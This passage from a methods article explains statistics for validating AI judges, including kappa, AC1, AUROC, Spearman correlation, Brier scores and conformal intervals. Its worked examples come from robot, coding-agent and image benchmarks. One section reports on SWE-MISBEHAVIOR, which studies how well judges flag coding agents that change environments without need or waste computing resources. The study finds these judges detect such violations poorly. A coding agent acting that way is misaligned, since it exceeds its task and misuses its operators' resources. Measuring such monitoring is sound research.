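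One person's flags were also unreliable, with a precision of 0.16. When the models rated each sentence separately instead of choosing between the two sentences, they found 38% to 52% of the unsupported pairs but also rejected many more good pairs. These estimates are rough because there were only 19 unsupported pairs, and some of those may reflect differences of dialect rather than mistakes in the benchmark.

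### Low kappa with high agreement

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) used text-only judges to check coding agents' logs for four kinds of misbehaviour. Three annotators labelled 200 runs, and their majority vote served as the reference. For changes to the computing environment that the task didn't require, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the reference on 92.5% of runs, but kappa was −0.01. For wasteful use of computing resources, agreement was 93.5% and kappa was −0.02.

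Two raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. When nearly every label is negative, the raters would agree on most items by chance. Kappa measures only agreement beyond chance, so a few disagreements can make it low. Do and colleagues attribute their low kappa values to this effect, since both kinds of violation were rare in much of their data.

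Kappa can be paradoxically low for an accurate judge when positives are rare. A judge that labels 95% of positives and 95% of negatives correctly has a kappa of only 0.26 at a base rate of 1%. Its precision is also low, at 0.16, so about five out of six of its flags are false. Whether a kappa of 0.26 understates the judge's quality depends on whether anyone will act on those flags.

The SWE-MISBEHAVIOR results are worse. If the agreement figures and the kappas describe the same 200 runs, the judge and the annotators never flagged the same run for either violation. Agreement of 92.5% leaves 15 disagreements on one violation, and there are 13 on the other. With so few disagreements, even one run flagged by both would have put kappa above zero. Kappa is near zero because the sample contains no evidence that the judge can detect these violations.

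Results for another kind of misbehaviour, failing to read the right files, also suggest that the base rate alone doesn't explain low kappas. Against the same human labels, and so with the same base rate, Gemini's kappa was 0.85, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.08 and DeepSeek-V3.2's was −0.01. Claude and DeepSeek each agreed with people on 85% of runs, about what a judge would get by always giving the more common answer. Do and colleagues also found that disagreements clustered in runs with very long logs, and they suspect that judges fail to track resource use in those runs. If they are right, this is a weakness of the judges, and using a different statistic would only hide it.

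### Gwet's AC1 and its critics

Researchers with lopsided labels often replace kappa with AC1, a coefficient that the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For yes-or-no labels, with *p* the average of the two raters' positive rates,

chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

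As one label becomes rare, this chance term shrinks towards zero, whereas kappa's grows towards one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this chance term can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters answer completely at random.

*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark for vision-language models, uses AC1 for its quality checks because two annotators marked most items "acceptable". They agreed on 91% of items, for an AC1 of 0.88. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for the same reason and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, which for yes-or-no labels equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) instead treats unequal classes as a reason to use kappa, choosing it over F1 on the grounds that it handles them well.

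In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) review the dispute and cite Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 rests on a different model of chance than kappa, so it measures something different rather than repairing kappa. They also note that AC1 can be positive when raters label independently of each other. For example, if two raters each flag a random 5% of items without looking at them, they will agree on 90.5% of items. Kappa is 0, but AC1 is (0.905 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.90.

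AC1 is therefore a poor way to detect a judge that approves everything. The judge that missed all three inaccurate descriptions has an AC1 of 0.97. For unneeded environment changes in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR, where the judge and annotators flagged none of the same runs, AC1 would be about 0.92.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. The usual verbal scale for kappa, on which values above 0.8 count as almost perfect, therefore shouldn't be applied to AC1, although *AnyGroundBench* does apply it.

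High agreement on negatives can still be worth reporting. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers working through a checklist of possible defects, whose job includes confirming that a defect is absent. They recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting raw agreement and the frequency of each label beside it. For a judge that has to find rare faults, labeling more faults is more useful, because AC1 can't make up for having too few labeled faults.

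### The direction of errors

The OSCAR judge passed too few of the validation clips. For the robot that succeeds 10% of the time, though, it would report a success rate of 15.6%. It still misses a third of the successes, but failures are now so common that wrongly passing a tenth of them more than makes up for it. The two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate is

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)] = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.34) = 0.23

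Below 23% this strict judge makes robots look better than they are. The total number of errors could not reveal this.

Errors can also favour particular systems. Tang and Qu tested 10 open language models on English and Quebec French pairs whose labels people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on pairs that an AI validator flagged than on those it accepted. The validator was removing good pairs that other language models tend to get wrong. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. The models' ranking barely changed, so the deletions mainly distorted the absolute scores.

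A team can test whether its judge's errors affect the main result by replacing the judge's labels with the human ones and recomputing. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) did this for a text-only judge with three possible labels. The judge and a human annotator agreed on 419 of 521 citation fields. The judge chose the same label in 60 of the 102 disagreements, so its errors leaned toward that label. Many of the disagreements came from two fields, the entry type and the digital identifier, and excluding those fields raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.84. But using the human labels changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, partly because exact matching had already settled 94% of fields without the judge.

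### What to report

The most useful results to report are the four counts: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. A reader can calculate every measure in this section from them. The report should also define the positive label, because "positive" might mean a successful attempt in one study and a violation in another.

The two error rates come next, with their denominators. The OSCAR judge missed 17 of 50 successes and passed 5 of 50 failures. The denominators matter because missing all of 3 faults is quite different from missing all of 300. These rates should also have confidence intervals, which a later section covers.

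Researchers should state whether the base rate occurred naturally or whether they set it when they drew the sample. If they balanced the sample on the judge's verdict, they should also report the judge's pass rate in the full pool.

The last figure is how often people agree with each other on the same items. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on administrative work in healthcare, had two reviewers grade each of 60 subtasks without seeing the judge's verdict. The reviewers agreed with each other on 56 of the 60 subtasks (93.3%), and 112 of their 120 individual grades matched the judge's (also 93.3%). An overall rate like this still needs the counts of wrong passes and wrong fails beside it, since all eight mismatches could be wrong passes.

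Agreement between the judge and one person should be compared with agreement between two people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked three text-only judges. For the judge that looked for memorised answers, kappa against the experts' combined label was 0.77, within the range of 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts. Using the combined label makes the judge look better. The study also compares the judges with each expert separately, and those kappas, from 0.66 to 0.88, are a fairer match for the figures between pairs of experts.

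## Correlating a graded confidence with a yes-or-no label

A graded confidence can distinguish two videos that receive the same verdict, such as one scored 0.97 and another scored 0.55. Researchers can use these scores to decide which items a person should review, or to move the threshold later without running the judge again. To validate the scores, they have to compare a number with a yes-or-no label. Many use the Spearman correlation, which behaves oddly when the label has only two values. The size of this effect depends on how many distinct scores the judge gives, and therefore on how the researcher obtained them.

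### Getting a graded confidence

The simplest way to get a graded confidence is to ask the judge for a percentage with its verdict. This uses a few extra tokens and works with any model. Sumyk and Kosovan used stated confidences because some vision-language models don't expose their token probabilities.

A confidence given as a whole percentage can take 101 values, but models may use far fewer. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, asked two small medical models for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each of their answers to 1,061 questions about medical images. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one model used only two numbers and the other used only one, so the second model's confidence could not rank its answers at all. These models rated their own answers rather than another system's output, but a judge's stated confidence could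 collapse to one or two values in the same way.

The second option is to read the probability of the answer token. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, built a measure called VQAScore on this. To test whether an image matches a caption such as "The moon is over the cow", they put the caption into a question that begins "Does this figure show" and asks for a yes or no. The score is

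VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question)

For video, they averaged the score over sampled frames. This method takes one pass through the model per image and doesn't require the model to generate an explanation. However, it requires access to the token probabilities, and a provider may return only those of the most likely tokens.

The model assigns some probability to tokens that express neither "yes" nor "no". In *Auditing the Judge*, a study of text-only judges, Gulati and Wunder (2026) therefore add up the probabilities of the tokens that express each answer and divide the "yes" total by the combined total. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, the normalised score is 0.75, whereas the raw score is 0.30. The raw and normalised scores can also rank items differently, because the probability assigned to other tokens varies from item to item.

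Token probabilities are sensitive to formatting. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) scores robot videos by the probability a model assigns to "True", which separated successes from failures more clearly than other tokens did. Wrapping the same prompt in Qwen3-VL-8B's chat format lowered the correlation between the model's progress scores and the order of the frames from 0.945 to 0.500. A validation therefore applies to a judge with a specific answer token and chat format.

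When a judge rates items from 1 to 5, averaging the five ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, produces a finer score than taking the most likely rating. Suppose the judge puts 60% on a rating of 4 for each of two videos, with the other 40% on 5 for the first video and on 1 for the second. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the weighted averages are 4.4 and 2.8. *TrustJudge* (2025), also about text-only judges, attributes much of the inconsistency in judges' scores to the information lost by keeping only the most likely rating.

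*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives an example of how weighted averages can break ties between ratings. A text-only judge compared a correct and an incorrect attempt 100 times. With ordinary 1 to 5 ratings, it gave both the same score 88 times. With weighted averages on the same scale, there were no ties, and the correct attempt scored higher 69 times. On a 20-point scale, the correct attempt scored higher 77 times.

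Asking the judge to reason before it answers can undo part of this gain. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that text-only judges often concentrate their probability on one rating after reasoning, so the weighted average is close to the most likely rating. Without the reasoning, the probabilities were more spread out and performance often improved.

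Finally, a researcher can run the judge several times with some randomness and count how often it answers yes. This needs no probabilities, but *K* runs take *K* times as much compute and give only *K* + 1 possible scores. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, averaging 16 ratings instead of using one cut the share of ties from 26.7% to 5.5%.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per item | Distinct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
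| Stated percentage | Text only | A few extra tokens | Up to 101, often far fewer |
| Probability of "Yes" | Token probabilities | One pass | Nearly continuous |
| Probability-weighted rating | Probability of each rating | One pass | Nearly continuous |
| Share of *K* verdicts that are yes | Text only | *K* runs | At most *K* + 1 |

### AUROC

Suppose a judge scores eight robot videos, four of which people labelled as successes. The numbers are invented.

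| Video | Human label | Probability of "Yes" | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 0.98 | 8 |
| B | Success | 0.93 | 7 |
| C | Success | 0.88 | 6 |
| D | Failure | 0.71 | 5 |
| E | Success | 0.64 | 4 |
| F | Failure | 0.35 | 3 |
| G | Failure | 0.12 | 2 |
| H | Failure | 0.04 | 1 |

AUROC is the probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. The 4 successes and 4 failures form 16 success-failure pairs. The judge orders 15 correctly, every pair except E and D, so AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. A judge that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that scores every success above every failure gets 1.

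AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw that curve, a researcher lowers the threshold step by step and plots sensitivity against the share of negatives that the judge wrongly passes. The area under the curve equals the pairwise probability.

AUROC compares positives only with negatives, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Adding another hundred failures like D, F, G and H would leave it at 0.94.

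Drawing more samples can raise the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues scored each answer from one of their medical models by how often fresh samples agreed with it, and the AUROC was 0.74 with two samples and 0.83 with eight. When they instead showed the model its own answer and used the probability that it would label the answer correct, the AUROC was only 0.61, even though that score is nearly continuous.

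### Spearman correlation with a binary label

To compute a Spearman correlation, a researcher replaces each variable by its ranks and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Tied items share the average of the ranks they occupy. In the example, the four failures share a label rank of 2.5 and the four successes share 6.5. A Pearson correlation doesn't change if those two values become 0 and 1, and for a variable that takes only those values it has a simple form:

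correlation = √(p(1 − p)) × (mean rank of positives − mean rank of negatives) / standard deviation of the ranks

Here *p* is the base rate, and the ranks are those of the judge's scores. We assume *n* items with no tied scores, *n₁* of them positive and *n₀* negative.

1. An item's rank is 1 plus the number of items below it. An average positive has (*n₁* − 1)/2 other positives below it and *n₀* × AUROC negatives. An average negative has (*n₀* − 1)/2 other negatives below it and *n₁* × (1 − AUROC) positives.
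2. Subtracting one mean rank from the other leaves *n* × (AUROC − ½), which is the same as (*n*/2) × (2 AUROC − 1).
3. The ranks from 1 to *n* have a standard deviation of √((*n*² − 1)/12), or about *n*/√12.
4. Putting these into the formula makes *n* cancel:

Spearman correlation = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 AUROC − 1)

In the example, the mean ranks are 6.25 and 2.75, a difference of 3.5, and the standard deviation is 2.29. The correlation is therefore 0.5 × 3.5 / 2.29 = 0.76. The short formula also gives 0.76. The approximation in step 3 matters even less with more items.

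The first factor sets a ceiling. Even a judge with an AUROC of 1 reaches only √(3p(1 − p)):

| Base rate | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 0.9 | AUROC 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

A perfect judge on a set with 10% positives has a correlation of 0.52, the same as a judge with an AUROC of 0.8 on a balanced set. The perfect judge's correlation is below 1 because its scores also rank the positives among themselves and the negatives among themselves, while the labels don't distinguish cases within either group.

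Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, show that no measure that treats the two variables alike can always give 1 to a perfect predictor, because a perfect judge's score determines the label but not the other way round. They propose an asymmetric rank correlation that scales by the variation in the outcome's ranks alone. For a yes-or-no outcome it equals 2 AUROC − 1 at any base rate, so a researcher who prefers a scale from −1 to 1 can report it instead of AUROC.

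### Ties in the scores

Tied scores make the judge's ranks less spread out, which changes the denominator. If *f* is the share of items at each distinct score, the full formula is

Spearman correlation = (2 AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p) / (1 − Σf³))

The sum Σ*f*³ is the probability that three items drawn at random, with replacement, all have the same score. It is close to 0 when nearly every item has a unique score, and the formula then reduces to the short one.

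Suppose the same judge had stated a confidence of 95 for videos A to C, 60 for D and E, and 5 for the rest, or had given only verdicts, with a threshold of 0.5 on the original probabilities:

| Score for the eight videos | Distinct values | AUROC | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 8 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 3 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Verdict | 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Converting the probabilities to verdicts discards information and lowers AUROC from 0.94 to 0.88, but the Spearman correlation rises slightly. The stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the probabilities only because its one tie happens to fall on the pair that the probabilities ordered wrongly. In AUROC, a tied pair counts as half a point instead of none.

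A judge that scores every success above every failure can still have a Spearman correlation below 1 with the human labels. If it gives every item a different score, the correlation is 0.87 when half the items are successes and 0.52 when 10% are, and it keeps falling as the base rate moves further from 50%. If the judge instead gives every success a 1 and every failure a 0, the correlation is 1 at either base rate. Spearman correlation therefore can't show whether a graded score is better than a plain verdict.

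Software can also introduce errors. The textbook shortcut formula for Spearman, which uses squared differences between ranks, assumes that neither variable has ties. For a perfect judge at a 10% base rate, it would give 0.64 instead of 0.52. Code that breaks ties by file order can also return a different result after someone sorts the file.

### Verdicts and the phi coefficient

With two yes-or-no variables, replacing values by ranks only relabels them, so the Spearman and Pearson correlations are the same. For a two-by-two table this correlation is also called the phi coefficient:

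phi = (true positives × true negatives − false positives × false negatives) / √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

For the OSCAR judge, the phi coefficient is (33 × 45 − 5 × 17) / √(50 × 50 × 38 × 62) = 1,400 / 2,427 = 0.58, which Wu and Gao report as a Pearson correlation.

A yes-or-no verdict also has an AUROC, which equals its balanced accuracy, here 0.78. A graded score without ties that had the same correlation of 0.58 on the same clips would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Readers who compare only the correlations would wrongly conclude that the two judges separate successes from failures equally well.

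Phi can reach 1 only if the judge and the annotators pass the same share of items. The OSCAR judge passed 38% and the annotators 50%, so phi could not have exceeded 0.78 even if the judge had passed no failures. Phi also depends on the base rate. If only 10% of items were successes and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, phi would fall from 0.58 to 0.46, while AUROC would stay at 0.78.

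### TOPReward's success detection

Chen and colleagues tested their method on 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts. The score for each attempt has two parts. For the first, they show the model progressively longer portions of the video and ask whether the robot has completed the task. For each portion, they compute the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "True" and "False", then subtract the average for the three shortest portions from the average for the three longest. For the second, they show the whole video and compare "Yes" with "No" in the same way. They rescale each part to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the test videos, then add the two.

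With Qwen3-VL-32B, AUROC was 0.965. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.939 and Robometer-4B, a model trained to recognise success, reached 0.930.

The base rate is 150/279, or 0.54. If no scores tie, the best result corresponds to a Spearman correlation of

√(3 × 0.54 × 0.46) × (2 × 0.965 − 1) = 0.86 × 0.93 = 0.80

If the robot succeeded on 10% of its attempts and AUROC stayed the same, the correlation would be 0.52 × 0.93 = 0.48. Someone who saw only the two correlations might think the judge had stopped working.

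Chen and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.94 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but this compares progress scores with the order of frames within successful videos. Every frame has its own place in that order, so the highest possible correlation is 1.

The AUROC of 0.965 may partly reflect differences between tasks. The dataset's collection of failed attempts holds only 156 episodes, some of them successes, so many of the 150 successes apparently come from a separate collection of successful attempts. The two collections cover 39 tasks and share only 6. If successes and failures mostly show different tasks, a judge can separate them partly by scoring some instructions higher than others. Subtracting the score for the start of the video should remove some of that effect, but probably not all.

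When AUROC is computed on items pooled from several tasks, a judge can score well just by telling the tasks apart. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90% of attempts to pick up a cube and 10% of attempts to stack two, with equal numbers of each. A judge that gave every pick-up attempt the same high score and every stacking attempt the same low score would have an AUROC of 0.90 without looking at any frames. Computing AUROC within each task and averaging the results would give this judge 0.5, which is chance level.

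### When to use AUROC and when to use precision and recall

AUROC is the better summary when the researcher chose the base rate, as with a balanced sample, or wants to compare results from sets with different base rates. Correlations can put judges in the wrong order. A judge with a Spearman correlation of 0.60 at a base rate of 50% has an AUROC of 0.85. One with a correlation of 0.45 at a base rate of 10% has an AUROC of 0.93 and separates the two classes better. If a paper gives only the correlation and the base rate, and the scores have few ties, a reader can convert:

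AUROC = ½ + correlation / (2√(3p(1 − p)))

This corrects for the base rate only. One of the sets may still contain harder items.

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. Gulati and Wunder prove that, at a fixed error rate, AUROC is a rescaled average of the share of errors reviewers would catch, taken over every amount of review from none to all. In one of their tests, a text-only judge checked answers to maths problems. The judge's probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.873, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations had 0.858. But when reviewers could check only the lowest-scored 5% of answers, the classifier's scores let them catch 9 percentage points more of the errors. Teams that know how much they can review should report the share of errors caught with that amount of review alongside AUROC.

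A precision-recall curve is more informative when positives are rare and people will act on each one. It plots precision against sensitivity (recall) as the threshold changes. Precision falls as positives become rarer, as it did for the OSCAR judge, even when AUROC stays the same.

The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate. Random scores give an area about equal to the base rate, so TOPReward's best result of 0.973 should be compared with a random baseline of about 0.54. To predict how a judge will perform in use, the researcher needs a test set with the same base rate as in use, or must reweight the items to match it. If the aim is to catch rare faults, the faults should be the positive class.

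Reporting both areas also lets readers check one against the other. For GVL, an older method that asks the model to write out progress numbers, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.728 and a precision-recall area of 0.893. With 150 successes and 129 failures, the precision-recall area can be at most about 0.87 when the AUROC is 0.728, so one of the two figures is probably wrong or comes from a different set of videos.

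### Ranking is not calibration

AUROC, Spearman correlation and precision-recall curves depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring every probability would leave them unchanged. Suppose a judge gives four successes scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94, and four failures 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70. Its AUROC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it passes all four failures too. A threshold of 0.92 would make every verdict right, and a later section explains how to choose one without overfitting. The scores would still be wrong as probabilities, since all four videos scored between 0.70 and 0.90 are failures.

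A score is calibrated if it matches frequencies, so that 80% of the items scored 0.8 are positive. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the judge's probability and the label, counted as 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − label)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The judge above scores 0.33, mostly because of its confident scores for failures. A judge that answered 0.5 for every video would do better, with 0.25, even though its answers would not depend on what the videos show.

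Xie and colleagues got a similar result in one test, where they trained a version of the confidence estimator proposed by Khanmohammadi and colleagues on one set of medical images and applied it to another. On the new set, its AUROC was 0.72, better than the 0.68 from sampling the model twice. But its Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.23 from sampling and the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Its Brier score on the original set was 0.10.

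In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), vision-language models rated how concrete words are and how easily they bring an image to mind. When the models saw visual noise beside the words, several kept their ratings close to the human scale but ranked the words less like humans did.

The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects both a judge's calibration and how well it separates the classes. It also depends on the base rate. A judge that always gives the base rate *p* as its confidence scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 on a balanced set and 0.09 when 10% of items are positive. A score of 0.09 is therefore good on the balanced set, but on the other set it is no better than always giving the base rate.

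The Brier score makes sense only for scores that are meant as probabilities. TOPReward's success score is a sum of two standardised quantities and can be negative, so computing its Brier score requires first converting it into a probability with separate labelled items. Gulati and Wunder similarly leave out calibration measures because their method uses only the ranking.

Sumyk and Kosovan report Brier scores, measured against the benchmarks' own success checks. On Windows tasks, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.71 and a Brier score of 0.091. If its verdicts follow from its probabilities at a threshold of 0.5, each wrong verdict has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the 29% of verdicts that were wrong would alone bring the Brier score to at least 0.073. A score of 0.091 would then mean that GPT-4o's typical confidence in its wrong verdicts was at most about 56%, even if it was completely certain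 whenever it was right. That would be remarkably good calibration for a stated percentage. The verdicts may instead not have followed from the probabilities at that threshold, which could be checked against the individual scores.

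## Agreement on graded ratings and on rankings of systems

People often grade answers on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for how well an answer fits an image. Grades largely remove the limit that yes-or-no labels put on correlation, but correlation still doesn't measure whether the judge's scores are too high or too low overall, so a judge that grades every answer one point too low can have a correlation of 1. The correlation also depends on whether each data point is a single answer, an average of several answers or a whole system.

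### Grades on single answers

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 5,717 model answers to questions about images. The answers cover 14 types of task, including charts, mathematics, photographs and aesthetics, and a single annotator graded each one from 1 to 5. The judges were LLaVA-Critic-7B (a small open model trained for evaluation), Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B (a general-purpose model) and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

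| | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini | Always answering 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 32.2% | 34.2% | 32.1% | 31.3% |
| Within one grade | 75.1% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Average size of error | 1.031 | 1.005 | 1.122 | 1.035 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | undefined |

The last column is calculated from the number of answers at each human grade. A program that gave every answer a 4, without using the image, would do about as well as the judges on the first three measures. Only the correlations show that the judges' grades contain any information about which answers are better, and the correlations are modest. If the grades followed a bell-shaped distribution, a judge with a correlation of 0.46 would put about 65% of pairs of answers in the same order as the human grades.

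On average, the judges' scores are closer to the middle of the scale than the annotator's. Answers that the annotator graded 1 received an average of 2.7 from LLaVA-Critic, 3.0 from Phi-4 and 1.9 from Gemini. Answers graded 5 received 4.3, 4.0 and 4.1 respectively. Some compression is unavoidable when two sets of grades correlate weakly, and noise in the human grades adds to it.

The squeeze can occur even when a judge often uses the ends of the scale. Phi-4 gave a 4 to about half of all answers, but Gemini gave a 1 or a 5 to 62% of them, compared with 34% for the annotator. Gemini's averages look moderate because many of its extreme scores are at the wrong end, so spreading its scores out further would make its errors larger.

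### Turning labelled errors into an interval

Conformal prediction attaches a range to each of the judge's scores so that the range contains the human grade with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It assumes only that the new items come from the same source as the labelled ones, so the errors can have any distribution. The simplest version has four steps.

1. Use some labelled items to fit a predictor of the human grade from the judge's output. Kumar and colleagues use the logarithms of the probabilities that the judge gives to the grades 1 to 5.
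2. On *n* other labelled items, compute the absolute difference between the predicted and the human grade.
3. Sort these errors and take the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new item, add this error to the predicted grade and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

With 19 labelled items, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 1.6 and the predicted grade for a new answer is 3.2, the interval runs from 1.6 to 4.8. The new answer's error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th when all 20 errors are sorted. It is no larger than 1.6 in 18 of those 20 positions, which gives the 90% coverage.

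This version makes every interval equally wide. Kumar and colleagues mainly use another variant, R2CCP, in which a small neural network spreads probability over 41 points along the scale. An item's error is larger when the network assigned less probability to the human grade, and the interval covers the points that pass a cutoff set from these errors. Intervals can therefore be narrower where the judge's output is more informative.

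They randomly split the data in half ten times, each time building the intervals on one half and testing them on the other. They describe fitting the network and setting the cutoff on the same half, which would weaken the formal guarantee. On the test half, though, the intervals contained the human grade 89% to 90% of the time, close to the target.

The intervals had an average width of 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic, 3.13 for Phi-4 and 2.85 for Gemini, on a scale from 1 to 5, where the maximum width is 4. A fixed range from 2 to 5 has a width of 3 and contains 88.8% of the human grades, so over the whole benchmark the intervals are hardly better than ones that ignore the judge. After Kumar and colleagues moved the ends to whole grades, 69% of the intervals ran from 1 to 5.

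The 90% figure is also an average over all items. Before that adjustment, LLaVA-Critic's intervals contained the human grade for more than 99% of the answers graded 3 but only 53% of those graded 1. The intervals are therefore least reliable for catching very bad answers.

Overconfident probabilities can still produce useful intervals. Gemini put more than 99% of its probability on one grade for 83% of answers, yet it had the narrowest intervals, because the small probabilities it gave the other grades still carried information. Combining the outputs of all three judges gave wider intervals (3.14) than using Gemini alone.

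### Widths by task and the ranking-scoring gap

When Kumar and colleagues built intervals separately for each type of task, the widths differed considerably. These are some of the results:

| Task set | LLaVA-Critic's correlation | LLaVA-Critic's width | Gemini's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench (aesthetics) | 0.40 | 2.08 | 2.14 |
| WIT (general knowledge) | 0.16 | 2.38 | 2.39 |
| COCO (photographs) | 0.36 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
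| ChartQA (charts) | 0.51 | 3.08 | 2.83 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 0.38 | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| DiffusionDB (generated images) | 0.09 | 3.41 | 3.38 |
| InfographicsVQA (infographics) | 0.41 | 3.50 | 2.93 |

LLaVA-Critic's interval widths run from 52% to 88% of the rating range. The paper's summary gives about 40% and 70%, apparently because it divides by 5 instead of 4. Ordering the tasks by interval width gives similar results for all three judges, which Kumar and colleagues take as evidence that width depends mainly on the task. Width also depends on the judge, since Gemini's intervals for infographics are much narrower than LLaVA-Critic's.

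A single cutoff for all tasks makes the intervals too wide on easy tasks. With separate cutoffs for easy, medium and hard groups, the average width on easy tasks fell from 3.55 to 2.96, measured in whole grades. On hard tasks it rose from 3.63 to 3.78, and coverage improved from 96.7% to 98.2%.

ChartQA has the highest correlation in the table but wide intervals, while WIT has a low correlation and narrow ones. Kumar and colleagues summarise this contrast in a ranking-scoring gap. For a scale with *K* grades,

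gap = |correlation| − (1 − width / (K − 1))

The gap is 0.51 − (1 − 3.08/4) = 0.28 for ChartQA and 0.16 − (1 − 2.38/4) = −0.24 for WIT. A positive gap means that the judge is better at ordering answers than at grading them.

The gap can't be interpreted without the correlation and interval width behind it, because a perfect judge (correlation 1, width 0) and a useless one (correlation 0, width 4) both have a gap of 0. A negative gap may not reflect skill at scoring, because intervals are also narrow when people give nearly every answer the same grade. The description "can rank" is also generous. Under the bell-shaped assumption, even ChartQA's correlation of 0.51 would mean ordering only about two in three pairs correctly.

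### Cleaner labels

LLaVA-Critic did far better on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions, each with a human grade averaged over at least three annotators. Exact agreement was 81%, the correlation was 0.91, and the average interval was 0.68 wide, 4.5 times narrower than before. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to better labels and a better-defined task.

Label quality surely matters, because one annotator's grades are noisier than an average over several. But the comparison changes the task, the rubric and the labels together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Even with clean labels, Phi-4 had a correlation of only 0.13 and a width of 3.60 on 924 of the captions. Having several people regrade some of the chart and mathematics answers would test the effect of labels more directly, since only the labels would change.

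### Averaging checklist answers

Many judges answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each output, and the output's score is the share of yes answers. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for images generated from several reference pictures. Five annotators answered the same questions as the judge, giving 5,924 majority-vote labels on 800 images, or about seven per image. Gemini-3-Pro's answers matched 85.3% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.64. The reported Pearson correlation is also 0.64, but the Spearman correlation is 0.86.

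Pearson and Spearman correlations are identical on yes-or-no data, so those two figures can't both have been calculated from single answers. The Spearman correlation presumably compares averaged scores, although Zheng and colleagues don't state the unit of analysis.

Averaging can raise a correlation because errors in opposite directions cancel, as wrong passes and wrong fails do in a pass rate. The gain depends on how the errors are distributed. Let *b* be the share of the variation in answers that lies between outputs, because some outputs are better overall, and assume it is the same for the judge and people. Let *r₁* be the correlation between the scores that outputs would get on a very long checklist, and *r₂* the correlation between answers about the same output. With *m* questions per output,

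correlation of single answers = b × r₁ + (1 − b) × r₂

correlation of averages = [b × r₁ + (1 − b) × r₂ / m] / [b + (1 − b) / m]

Suppose *b* is 0.3, *r₁* is 0.95 and *r₂* is 0.51. With the same judge, the correlation is 0.64 for single answers, 0.85 for averages of 8 and 0.92 for averages of 30. If *r₁* and *r₂* were equal, averaging would not change the correlation. Averaging also helps little when the judge misreads an entire image, for example by missing that the wrong person is in it, because many of its answers are then wrong in the same direction.

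In *WorldExam*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with the majority vote of three annotators on 5,793 checklist questions about 800 generated videos. They report agreement only for whole-video scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.86 overall and ranged from 0.70 for social interactions to 0.90 for completing a goal. This supports comparing videos by their total scores, but a developer who wants to know which question a video failed would need the agreement on single answers. The annotators saw the same ten frames as the judge, so the check can't reveal mistakes caused by events between those frames.

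### Ranking systems

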